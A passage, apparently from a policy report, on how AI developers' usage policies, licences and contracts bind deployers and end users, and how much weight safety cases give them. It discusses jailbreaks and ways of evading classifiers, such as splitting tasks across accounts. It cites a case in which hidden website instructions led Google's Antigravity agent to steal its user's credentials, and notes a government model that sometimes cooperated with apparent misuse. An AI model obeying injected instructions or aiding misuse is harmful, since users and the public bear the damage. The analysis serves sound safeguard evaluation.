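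Shared causes do more damage when a safety case treats the firms as backups for each other. Suppose Birch and Cedar each run a filter that misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, 1% of dangerous requests get past both filters. But if both firms built their filters from Alder's model, and half of each filter's misses come from the same blind spot in that model, about 5% get past both. McDermid and colleagues expect models with the same training data to have similar limitations, and warn that controls adapted from the same underlying model may inherit the same weaknesses.

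### Why a duty on deployers can make the developer do less

The calculation so far has taken Alder's own safety work as fixed, but a developer that knows its customers must meet a safety condition may do less itself. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the model for one market. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety, and the specialist can then add more. The two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either firm or both.

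In an example from an earlier version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues let the developer bring the product to a safety level *b*₀ at a cost of *b*₀². The specialist then raises it to *b*₁ at a cost of (*b*₁ − *b*₀)². The revenue equals *b*₁. In the paper, the firms bargain over how to share it, but an equal split simplifies the arithmetic.

- With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25, because beyond that point extra safety costs a firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches 0.5. Each firm earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, so its profit is 0.1875.
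- Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The product already exceeds this level, so the rule looks harmless. But if the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49 itself. This costs 0.2401, and half of the revenue is 0.245, so the specialist still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer now earns 0.245 at no cost, which is more than it earned before.

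Final safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, but the developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero. A lower floor can do more harm. With an equal split, the developer gains by investing nothing whenever the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, so a floor just above 0.375 leaves the product about a quarter less safe than it would be with no floor.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple game, where the firms invest only in safety, some weak floor backfires for any revenue split that gives both firms a share. The later version of the paper proves that weak floors on the specialist can also backfire when the firms can invest in the model's performance as well as its safety. This result holds for a wide class of games in which both firms would invest in both without regulation. A floor above the level that the firms would have reached anyway does not backfire, and neither does a floor on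 the developer alone.

Regulation that sets minimum safety levels for both firms can make both better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles, and with an equal split each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The regulation lets each firm rely on the other to meet its minimum. Promises to invest more would not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would do better by breaking its promise. The developer, knowing this, would invest less from the start.

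With a flow-down clause, the developer sets the floor, and the model's results are more encouraging if the developer can enforce it. In the same example, the developer would set a floor of 1.125 for the specialist and raise its own investment to 0.375. Safety would more than double, but the specialist would make no profit. This result doesn't apply if the developer can't enforce the clause. If a reviewer gives full credit for an unenforceable clause, the incentive to free-ride may return, because the developer can then pass its safety case without doing the work.

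The model treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply, but a specialist's careful testing of a medical app cannot fully replace a developer's work on refusing weapons requests. It also assumes that revenue rises with safety, which fits harms that customers notice better than catastrophes that fall on strangers, and that firms either comply with every safety floor or leave the market. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law. The model shows that a duty on one firm can change what another firm does, but not how often this happens.

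### The case for duties downstream

Some safety work can only happen downstream. Laufer gives the example of a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. The model's developer cannot foresee every clinical use, so the software company has to validate the summaries, decide when a human must review them, and watch for errors. But the software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the model, so neither firm can do all the safety work alone.

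Downstream firms can also undo the developer's safety work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers firms that modify a model, for example by training it further or connecting it to tools. A developer may have trained the model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream firm could override that training. The firm could also accidentally make the model more dangerous by improving a legitimate ability that somebody else can misuse. Rules that bind only the original developer might miss both problems.

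Williams and colleagues object that these firms are numerous, varied and often small, and may lack the access or information they need to assess the risk. They expect that rules will have to require upstream developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, perhaps by limiting which modifications customers can make. They would add duties only for downstream firms that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These firms might have to test their modified models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. The proposals do not cover companies that use a model as it is, which would include Cedar if it only sends requests to Alder's model.

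Cedar still knows that Dogwood is a laboratory, and it can ask which of Dogwood's employees have a good reason to work with toxic substances. A condition requiring Cedar to ask this and record the answer uses knowledge that only firms lower in the chain have. But if Cedar is made responsible for recognising every disguised request for a chemical weapon, the job falls to a firm that probably knows less than Alder about how the model fails.

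## What use policies, licences and contracts say and whom they bind

AI developers set out their conditions for deployers in usage policies, licences and commercial contracts, mostly as lists of forbidden uses. These lists vary widely, and the end user may not have agreed to any of them.

### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. For each developer, he checked the terms of service on its website, then the licence of its best-known model, then any other document that these made binding. He read every policy line by line, sorted the prohibited uses into 127 distinct categories, and recorded which developers named each one. He counted a category only when the wording was nearly identical, so a developer that banned the same thing in different words could be recorded as not naming it.

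Anthropic's policy covered 69 of the 127 categories, OpenAI's and Cohere's covered 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates covered six. Of the 30 policies, 26 explicitly prohibited misinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons. Klyman warns against treating these counts as a measure of strength, because all 30 policies also prohibited illegal content. Someone who gets bomb-making instructions from a model probably breaks all of them. But a general ban on illegality gives little guidance to staff who review suspicious requests, since a question about making a virus more transmissible may not break any law.

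Google had one policy for all its generative models. Meta included its policy in the Llama 2 licence, so people who downloaded the weights also received the restrictions. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, used that licence.

Developers that released their weights prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for those that did not. Klyman suggests that many open developers copy a long standard list from a ready-made licence. The average leaves out the many open developers that have no policy. Adding a prohibition also has little downside for an open developer if it cannot enforce the list against individual users.

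The gap may also be due to chance. The standard deviation was 13.5 for the 12 open developers and 15.1 for the 18 closed ones, so the difference of 4.5 has a standard error of about 5.3. The figures don't establish that open developers forbid more, but there is no sign that open developers write shorter lists because they have less power to enforce them.

A developer's list of prohibited uses may not apply to its downloadable model. Klyman counted 38 such uses for the French developer Mistral, but they came from the terms for its API and chatbot. Mistral released the weights of its Mixtral-8x7B model under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that does not restrict use.

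### The policies of late 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to the company's products, including people who use another firm's product built on Anthropic's model, Claude. The current version takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the law firm Marks & Clerk. This version extends the ban on weapons to the software and components that make them work, after Anthropic reported attempts to build guidance and control software. The ban on biological and chemical weapons includes modifying an agent to make it more lethal, more transmissible or harder to detect.

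Some of the policy's requirements resemble the assumptions of use that suppliers write for car parts and railway signals. If a company lets Claude control equipment that could injure people, the equipment must let a qualified person stop it at any time and must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any limits on speed, force or dose. For example, if a clinic lets Claude adjust an infusion pump, the pump or an independent controller must reject an excessive dose.

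Such a limit is an engineering control and could count towards a safety case if it exists and works. But the usage policy does not require the clinic to send Anthropic test results or an assessor's report, so Anthropic would need another way to confirm that the limit exists and works.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, are shorter but also cover weapons, malicious cyber activity and attempts to circumvent safeguards. A new rule requires OpenAI's prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Companies that only build the models into a product do not need approval. In the hypothetical chain from Alder to Dogwood, Birch would need approval because it resells access, but Cedar, which sells an app, would not.

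OpenAI used to vet apps too. According to its changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their apps two weeks later. It replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring for violations. Unlike approval, which could stop a dangerous app before anyone used it, monitoring can only find violations after use has begun.

Both companies reserve broad enforcement powers, and both can agree different terms with some government customers. Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation to warn users or to limit or end their access. OpenAI may withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect people or its service, and it lets users appeal. OpenAI also reserves the right to review and test apps that other firms offer through its services, but under its terms for those apps it is "not obligated to monitor"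 them. A developer that relies on such powers in a safety case also needs to show how often it uses them. In 2023, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

Use terms can also make independent evidence harder to get. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits bypassing its safeguards without permission. Outside researchers who test safeguards therefore risk losing access. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

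### The deployer's responsibility for its users

Anthropic's policy is written to apply to end users, but many of them have a contract only with the deployer. Under xAI's customer agreement (xAI, 2025), end users have no "direct contractual relationship" with xAI, and the customer is responsible to xAI for each end user.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow "Customer and its Users" to use the model only in compliance with the terms, which include the usage policy. They do not require the customer to copy the policy into its own contracts. The only notice they expressly require the customer to give its users is that the model's factual claims may be wrong and should be checked.

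Anthropic's earlier terms for customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud required them to "use reasonable efforts to ensure" that their own users complied (Anthropic, 2024). An archived version of its general commercial terms contained the same duty. A deployer that did nothing about its users would have broken that rule, even if none of them misbehaved. Under the current wording, a deployer that leaves the restrictions out of its customer contracts breaches nothing until one of its users breaks the policy.

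The 2025 text of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* is stricter, since the deployer promises that it "will not permit End Users" to violate OpenAI's policies. But this wording also leaves the deployer to decide how to prevent violations. It is not a flow-down clause, so OpenAI cannot check compliance just by reading the deployer's contracts.

A careful deployer will pass the restrictions on to its users to protect itself. Marks & Clerk advise companies that build on Claude to consider whether their own terms cover conduct that would breach Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has two main sanctions. It may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes any of the customer's users is violating the policy, and if someone sues Anthropic over use that broke the policy, the customer must defend the claim and pay what a court awards.

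The terms otherwise limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but this cap does not apply to the duty to pay for such lawsuits. A deployer that spent $5,000 on the service could therefore owe $50 million. A bank would take this seriously, but a start-up with three employees and no assets could not pay, so owing $50 million may deter it no more than owing $500,000. Meta's Llama licences also make users cover claims against the company, and Klyman sees such clauses as a way for developers to shift responsibility for risky uses onto users.

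Anthropic's commercial terms give it no right to inspect a customer's records or premises, but customers must cooperate with "reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify who they are and how they use the model. In the hypothetical chain, a developer with these terms could ask its immediate customer for copies of the customer's contracts, but the customer would choose what to send. Large distributors often negotiate their own contracts, and Klyman notes that it is unclear how far these alter the published policies.

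### Responsible AI Licences

The best-known behavioural-use licences are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. Their copy-forward clause requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to attach the same restrictions. If a university adapts a RAIL model for medical research and publishes the result, a company that downloads it receives the same restrictions and must attach them to any version it publishes.

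Klyman cites an argument that these restrictions are ineffective because nobody who receives the model has to enforce them against the next person, and the original developer cannot sue people further down the chain. The restrictions may also not cover separate software that uses the model's output. For example, one company might summarise messages with the model and send the summaries to another company's surveillance program.

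A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so whether a developer can sue anyone else depends largely on copyright. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a protected work without permission. But Klyman says it is unclear whether copyright protects machine-learning models. One reason for doubt is that copyright protects human authorship, while a training algorithm sets the weights automatically. If copyright does not protect the weights, someone who gets a copy from a file-sharing site needs no licence and has not agreed to any contract.

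Even if copyright law supported its claim, the developer would have to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and persuade a court to order them to stop or pay damages. In a 2024 blog post with the same title as his study, Klyman wrote that the legality of enforcing RAIL restrictions was untested and that few people were paid to enforce them.

The developer's options therefore depend on how someone came to use the model.

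| Person | Agreed to the developer's terms? | What the developer can do under them |
|---|---|---|
| User with an account at the developer | Yes | Limit or close the account |
| Deployer that buys access | Yes | Suspend the deployer, or make it pay for claims by third parties |
| The deployer's user | Often only to the deployer's terms | Put pressure on the deployer |
| Person who accepts a licence and downloads the weights | Yes, if the acceptance is valid | End the licence and sue |
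| Person who gets a copy from someone else | Perhaps not | Sue, if copyright protects the weights |
| Person who steals the weights | No | Nothing, though other laws may apply |

The terms tend to have the least force over people who run their own copy of the weights, and the developer cannot block their requests either.

### Clouds that host many developers' models

A cloud company that offers models from several developers has to deal with several policies at once. Klyman compared developers' policies across the 127 categories, counting two policies as matching on a category if both named it or both left it out. Amazon's cloud distributed models from Amazon itself, Anthropic and five other developers. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on less than 60% of the categories, so it differed from each on more than 50.

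The method explains part of this, because strict word matching makes similar bans look different. The measure also makes short policies look alike. The shortest lists in the study had six and seven items, and even if they had nothing in common, they would match on 114 of 127 categories (90%) because both would omit them. But some differences are real, and a cloud company has to decide how to handle them.

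A cloud company could build separate monitoring for each developer's policy. Public tools for filtering prompts and answers might help, but Klyman found little evidence that companies had used them for this purpose. He also doubts that a cloud company would have the expertise to enforce a policy stricter than its own.

Alternatively, the cloud company could combine the strictest rule in each category into one policy for every model. AI21 Labs, one of the developers on Amazon's cloud, did not let customers post generated text automatically on public sites where more than 100 people might see it. Under the combined policy, a customer that used Meta's model to post automatic weather updates on such a site would break this rule, even though Meta had no such rule itself. The cloud company would have a commercial reason not to enforce the rule.

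Policies also change. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021, and a cloud company that hosts models from many developers has to keep up with all their revisions. Databricks, a data platform, has a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation, which is the version before the current one. Any platform that copies a policy has to replace the copy after each update, or its customers may follow rules that no longer apply.

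The developer may also be unable to see whether customers comply. Under Anthropic's 2024 terms for access through Google's cloud, the company received data to monitor compliance with its policy, but not the content of requests and answers. The terms gave the example of a notification about how much a customer used the service. A sudden jump in volume might point to a spam operation, but usage data would not distinguish someone who asked a few careful questions about nerve agents from any other light user.

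### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to firms that build the models into their own systems and to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Klyman points out that the Act does not require providers to enforce the policies or to prohibit any particular use. China's 2023 rules go further and require providers of generative AI services to act against users who use the services for illegal activities, for example by issuing warnings or suspending the service.

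The AI Act also requires every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, to give downstream firms a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find this duty too vague. A developer could describe its model as good at a wide range of tasks, with a few general caveats, and a downstream firm would have few ways to demand more detail. The firm may then know which uses the developer forbids but not how the model is likely to fail.

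The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. For the most capable models, the developer must assess the risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must adopt safeguards in proportion to those risks and keep monitoring after release. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict deployment or refrain from it. These duties relate to the risk itself, so publishing a use policy seems unlikely to be enough to meet them, though enforcing one could help.

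Under other European rules, a written restriction can affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, which include some used by courts and schools, and it classifies systems partly by the use the provider intends. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. Under the draft, a disclaimer is not enough if these documents indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

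Yet under a 2026 amendment to the Act, a written restriction can release a provider from a duty. If another company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the original provider must normally supply technical documentation, explain the system's known failures and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that the system should not be adapted to become high-risk. A company that adapts the system anyway therefore gets less information about how it fails.

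### The case for terms that nobody enforces

Klyman argues that even an unenforced policy may be useful, because most users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy, and companies will probably comply to avoid legal risk.

The argument about honest users justifies less credit in a safety case than it may seem to. Klyman says these users comply because they have no interest in generating prohibited content, in which case the policy has not changed what they do. A policy reduces risk only if it deters someone who would otherwise have done something harmful.

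Use policies are more likely to change what companies do than what individuals do. An insurer might plan to let Claude reject claims automatically, until its lawyers find that Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review such decisions. The insurer could lose money in a lawsuit and does not want Anthropic to suspend the service, so it might add a reviewer even if Anthropic never checks. Klyman also thinks that policies may limit what corporate users do, but doubts that they fundamentally change the behaviour of the average individual.

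The threat of a closed account or a breach-of-contract claim adds little deterrence for someone already willing to risk prison for a chemical weapons attack. Klyman also mentions vulnerable people who turn to a model for help harming themselves. A policy can hold them responsible for the request, but they are in no position to act as a safeguard.

An attacker can manipulate an AI agent without being its user or agreeing to any developer's terms. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case in which instructions hidden in a website led Antigravity, an AI agent from Google, to steal its user's credentials and code. Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for the actions of the agents they run, but in an attack like this the user is the victim.

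## What weight developers' safety frameworks and reports give to use terms

Anthropic largely keeps its usage policy out of its argument about catastrophic risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company handles those risks, leaves "other concerns" to the usage policy and to research on AI's effects on society. Other developers' frameworks also start from what a model can do, which banning a use does not change.

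### How the frameworks decide what a model needs

A frontier safety policy describes how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to any it finds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies on nine elements, which include capability thresholds and security for model weights but not terms of use. All twelve policies include deployment mitigations, which METR defines as access and model-level measures against unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities. Closing the accounts of people who break a usage policy could fit this definition, but an unenforced policy would not.

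The table shows how six of the developers decide whether a model needs more protection. Anthropic's row describes its policy before a rewrite in February 2026.

| Developer | What the developer assesses | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction | Safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
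| OpenAI | Whether the model gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Whether the model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Mitigations, with conditions for halting release or development |
| Meta | Whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | An end to development if the risk is critical and Meta cannot mitigate it |
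| Microsoft | How much the model would help someone make a weapon, from low to critical | Decisions about mitigations and release |
| xAI | Quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage the risk |

Use terms can count in these schemes only as part of the safeguards, in the last column, and the developer has to show that they reduce the risk. Microsoft rates a model as low risk for weapons if it does not respond to questions about attacks. A use term that forbids such questions therefore cannot lower the model's rating, although training the model to refuse them can.

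In the passage METR quotes, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities. The tiers may also take other factors into account, including risk estimates. A condition on downstream firms could probably affect a model's tier only through such an estimate, and the developer would need a figure for how often those firms comply.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, groups mitigations into five kinds: limits on what a model knows, training in how it behaves, detection and intervention, access control, and help for outside defenders such as governments. It places acceptable-use policies under access control, where they guide staff who decide whether a customer may have a version with weaker safeguards. For example, a developer might let medical researchers discuss pathogens more freely after checking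 who they are and what they plan to do. Used this way, a policy sets admission criteria, and it can work even if applicants are dishonest, provided staff check their claims.

The Forum says classifiers (software that detects dangerous content) and monitoring of end users "may also be relevant" to downstream developers, which leaves those firms to decide whether to use them.

### Terms as background and terms with enforcement

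In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists separate safeguards for two groups of models. Weaker models, up to Claude Sonnet 4, get baseline safeguards called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2). Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, get ASL-3 safeguards, which should withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

Anthropic's ASL-2 list starts with the usage policy and its enforcement, followed by training the model to refuse harmful requests, checks on customers who train the model further, and channels for reporting dangerous answers. Anthropic does not estimate how much risk any of these removes. It says it gives less detail about them because the models' limited capabilities already keep the catastrophic risk low. Its argument therefore relies on those limited capabilities rather than on the usage policy.

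Anthropic's ASL-3 list leaves out the usage policy, as did the six layers in its earlier safeguards plan of May 2025. The list includes classifiers that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones, access controls, rewards for hackers who find ways past the classifiers, searches of the dark web for such methods, and security for the model weights.

The usage policy has a larger role in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer restrict the model's behaviour, quickly detect and act on violations of the usage policy, or both. The developer would also need a strong case that users cannot reliably get around these measures.

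Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The company clearly enforces its terms, but the number does not show how many dangerous users it missed.

Anthropic gives its overall risk ratings as phrases such as "very low", so they can't be used to calculate how much credit it gives any one safeguard. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that a strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium".

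### Access for vetted customers

Some customers have good reasons to ask for what the classifiers block. The version history of Anthropic's scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from October 2024 to adjust safeguards for partners after assessing their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Anthropic called this vetting a "compensating control", meant to make up for the protection lost when other safeguards are relaxed.

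In 2026 Anthropic began restricting access to whole models, first offering Claude Mythos Preview only to certain customers. It then released another model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its system card. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, a programme that has used Anthropic's models to find software flaws.

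The conditions for weaker safeguards vary, and Anthropic does not always do the checking.

| Who has access | What Anthropic relaxes | Main condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large life sciences company, with up to 10,000 exemptions | Classifiers | Employees must demonstrably need access, and the company must meet security requirements | Anthropic, which also monitors use |
| Staff on secret US government networks | Classifiers and some refusals | A security clearance | The US government |
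| Partners using Mythos 5 | Biology and cybersecurity safeguards | Selection as a trusted partner | Anthropic |
| Contractors who tested models or rated their answers, until April 2026 | Biology classifiers, and the records they would have produced | A job with one of Anthropic's vendors | The vendor |

Until November 2025, Anthropic gave large organisations exemptions that covered everyone in the organisation. It now grants them to individual employees but still reviews security for the organisation as a whole. A few hundred other users also have exemptions.

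Anthropic is willing to serve as many cleared government users as it has capacity for, and notes that millions of people hold US clearances. It trained the government model to refuse less, and in tests the model sometimes cooperated with apparent misuse beyond what Anthropic intended. Protection therefore comes mostly from the government's screening and isolated networks. The Forum thinks access controls without detailed monitoring may be more appropriate for classified work, but without that monitoring, a user who passes the screening and later turns malicious is harder to detect.

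Cybersecurity customers may also have to make promises about how they work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. It did so after incidents in testing environments run by third parties. Such a promise is more likely to prevent accidents than deliberate attacks.

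Anthropic's risk reports do not rate how well restricting access limits cyber risk. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that offensive cyber is not one of the scaling policy's four threat models, so the August report has no chapter or rating for it. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company assesses cyber risk under a separate compliance framework. This assessment is becoming more necessary, since Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released.

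Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) provides one piece of evidence that seems to favour restricted access. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all but one of the misuse cases involved only the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But the Fable and Mythos models were available for only part of that period, and the Mythos models had few users. The figures also leave out any misuse Anthropic did not find.

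### The contractors nobody had counted

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company disclosed this in its August risk report. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

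Anthropic had left the vetting to outside vendors, many of which had no screening that could stop even the least sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic said an attacker could probably have got a job red-teaming its models (testing them for weaknesses).

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

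This is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about red-teamers. Even if 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about one time in twenty. A malicious red-teamer would also be hard to recognise, because the job is to ask dangerous questions.

In February, Anthropic counted the life sciences company's 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other exemptions and its government users, but did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Over the eleven months, those platforms gave access without the classifiers to about five times as many people as the exemptions it had counted outside government. Anthropic has since changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, but it also thinks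 the gap makes other unknown gaps more likely.

The vendors were in a similar position to deployers in a flow-down chain. Anthropic relied on them to know who was using its models, and a contract requiring them to vet staff would have helped only if the vetting could detect the people Anthropic was worried about.

### What the developer can see through a cloud partner

Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's clouds, and checks that all three block the same content. These tests give direct evidence that the classifiers work through intermediaries, without relying on the cloud companies' promises. But they do not test whether anyone investigates suspicious customers. Prompts sent through ordinary accounts would also miss a flag that turns the classifiers off for someone else, which is how the contractor gap arose.

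Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the developer does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can review the conversation later. The Forum says stored logs help developers find patterns that real-time detection misses. It also warns that people can get past some classifiers by splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

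Anthropic no longer offers zero data retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* (2026) requires prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, starting on 9 June 2026. The terms for its other models have not changed.

Storing conversations for thirty days may not be long enough for the threat that worries Anthropic most, since it expects a biological weapons project to take months. By the end of the third month, only the last thirty days of conversations would still be stored. Regular reviews could catch the earlier ones before they are deleted, but Anthropic said in February that it had given less priority to analysing traffic after the event for biological misuse, because it had not found the results actionable enough.

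### Anthropic's February argument without its use terms

Anthropic originally concluded in February that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". The argument is detailed enough to test what happens if the usage policy is removed.

Anthropic argues that its weaker models would contribute little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. Removing the acceptable-use policy would not change this argument, which depends on the models' limited capability. The evidence for that limited capability is mixed. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those using Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%, or 1.7 times as much. Participants using the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as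 much as the internet group. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the company gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards because it could not confidently rule out the need for them.

If Anthropic is wrong about the weaker models, the usage policy is unlikely to be enough to support its argument. The company says widely known jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) work on most models without classifiers like its own.

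For the stronger models, the argument has four main steps.

1. A non-expert needs months to make a biological weapon and has to ask the model dozens of questions along the way.
2. The attacker therefore needs a jailbreak that works on almost any relevant question without making the answers much worse.
3. Such jailbreaks are rare. Anthropic had not learned of any public ones since it introduced its improved classifiers in May 2025.
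4. Other routes, such as stealing the weights or misusing a trusted customer's exemption, are unlikely to succeed.

These steps do not depend on the usage policy. Without it, the classifiers would block the same requests and the conclusion would still hold. Anthropic might find it harder to justify closing an account, but it does not rely on account closures here either.

Some narrower contract terms support the argument. Hackers who test the classifiers must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic pays them up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak that works across the test questions. Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that these hackers and other testers found. The agreement helps keep working jailbreaks out of public view until Anthropic fixes them, so the third step would be weaker without it. The fourth step would be weaker if exempt customers had no duty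 to protect their access. Both terms apply to people or organisations that Anthropic can identify, and the hackers have a financial reason to cooperate.

The first two steps are more open to dispute. In a commentary, thezvi argues that one conversation might be enough if it solved the problem holding an attacker back. Anthropic accepts that it would be less confident in its safeguards if short interactions gave substantial help.

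A patient attacker could also wait for an effective public jailbreak. Anthropic had earlier expected these to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would allow up to 9 to 18 days of access over a 90-day project, which could be enough for dozens of questions. By February it knew of no day in the previous six months when one had been available, which is better evidence for the third step than the earlier forecast. Private jailbreaks are harder to rule out. Anthropic's searches found none, but it cannot tell whether none exist or the searches missed the places where people trade them.

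## Models and experiments on whether rules and bans deter misuse

Anthropic's February argument does not depend on closing accounts, so it does not estimate how much risk closing them removes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate this. It assumes that a misuser who loses an account has to spend hours getting another, and that some will give up. Experiments on written terms and warnings instead test whether people hold back because they have read that something is forbidden.

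### The example safety case

The safety case is for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could give real help to someone trying to cause large-scale harm, so the developer has to base its argument on its safeguards. The case's top-level claim, supported by three others, is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths a year.

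- The assistant could exceed the limit only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. The evidence is experts' assessment of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities.
- If the safeguards keep running and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer counts only attempts that take a novice more than two weeks.

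The safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers on requests and answers, know-your-customer checks (which verify who a customer is), account bans, reports to the police, and payments for people who report jailbreaks. Usage policies are not on the list, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that developers turn statements in these policies, such as a ban on malicious cyber attacks, into requirements that the safeguards must meet.

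The developer tests the safeguards before release and keeps testing them afterwards. If it forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone found a jailbreak that worked on every question. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so one month was enough time to respond. They say this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because the developer could not react in time.

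### How the developer measures the cost of a ban

In the main evaluation, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get useful answers to them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

The testers keep their accounts throughout, because real bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic. When testers would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds hours to their recorded time. Their pay depends on their results, so they still have a reason to avoid bans.

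A separate ban evaluation, in which another red team tries to get past the identity checks, measures how many hours to add for each ban. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot try. If the main evaluation records six bans and a replacement account takes 15 hours to get, the developer adds 90 hours.

Clymer and colleagues say the ban evaluation needs to be done only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because replacement accounts could become easier to get even if the checks stay the same. Using two separate teams could also miss the most dangerous people, who are good both at avoiding detection and at getting new accounts. They would lose much less time than the two average results suggest.

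### How lost time becomes expected harm

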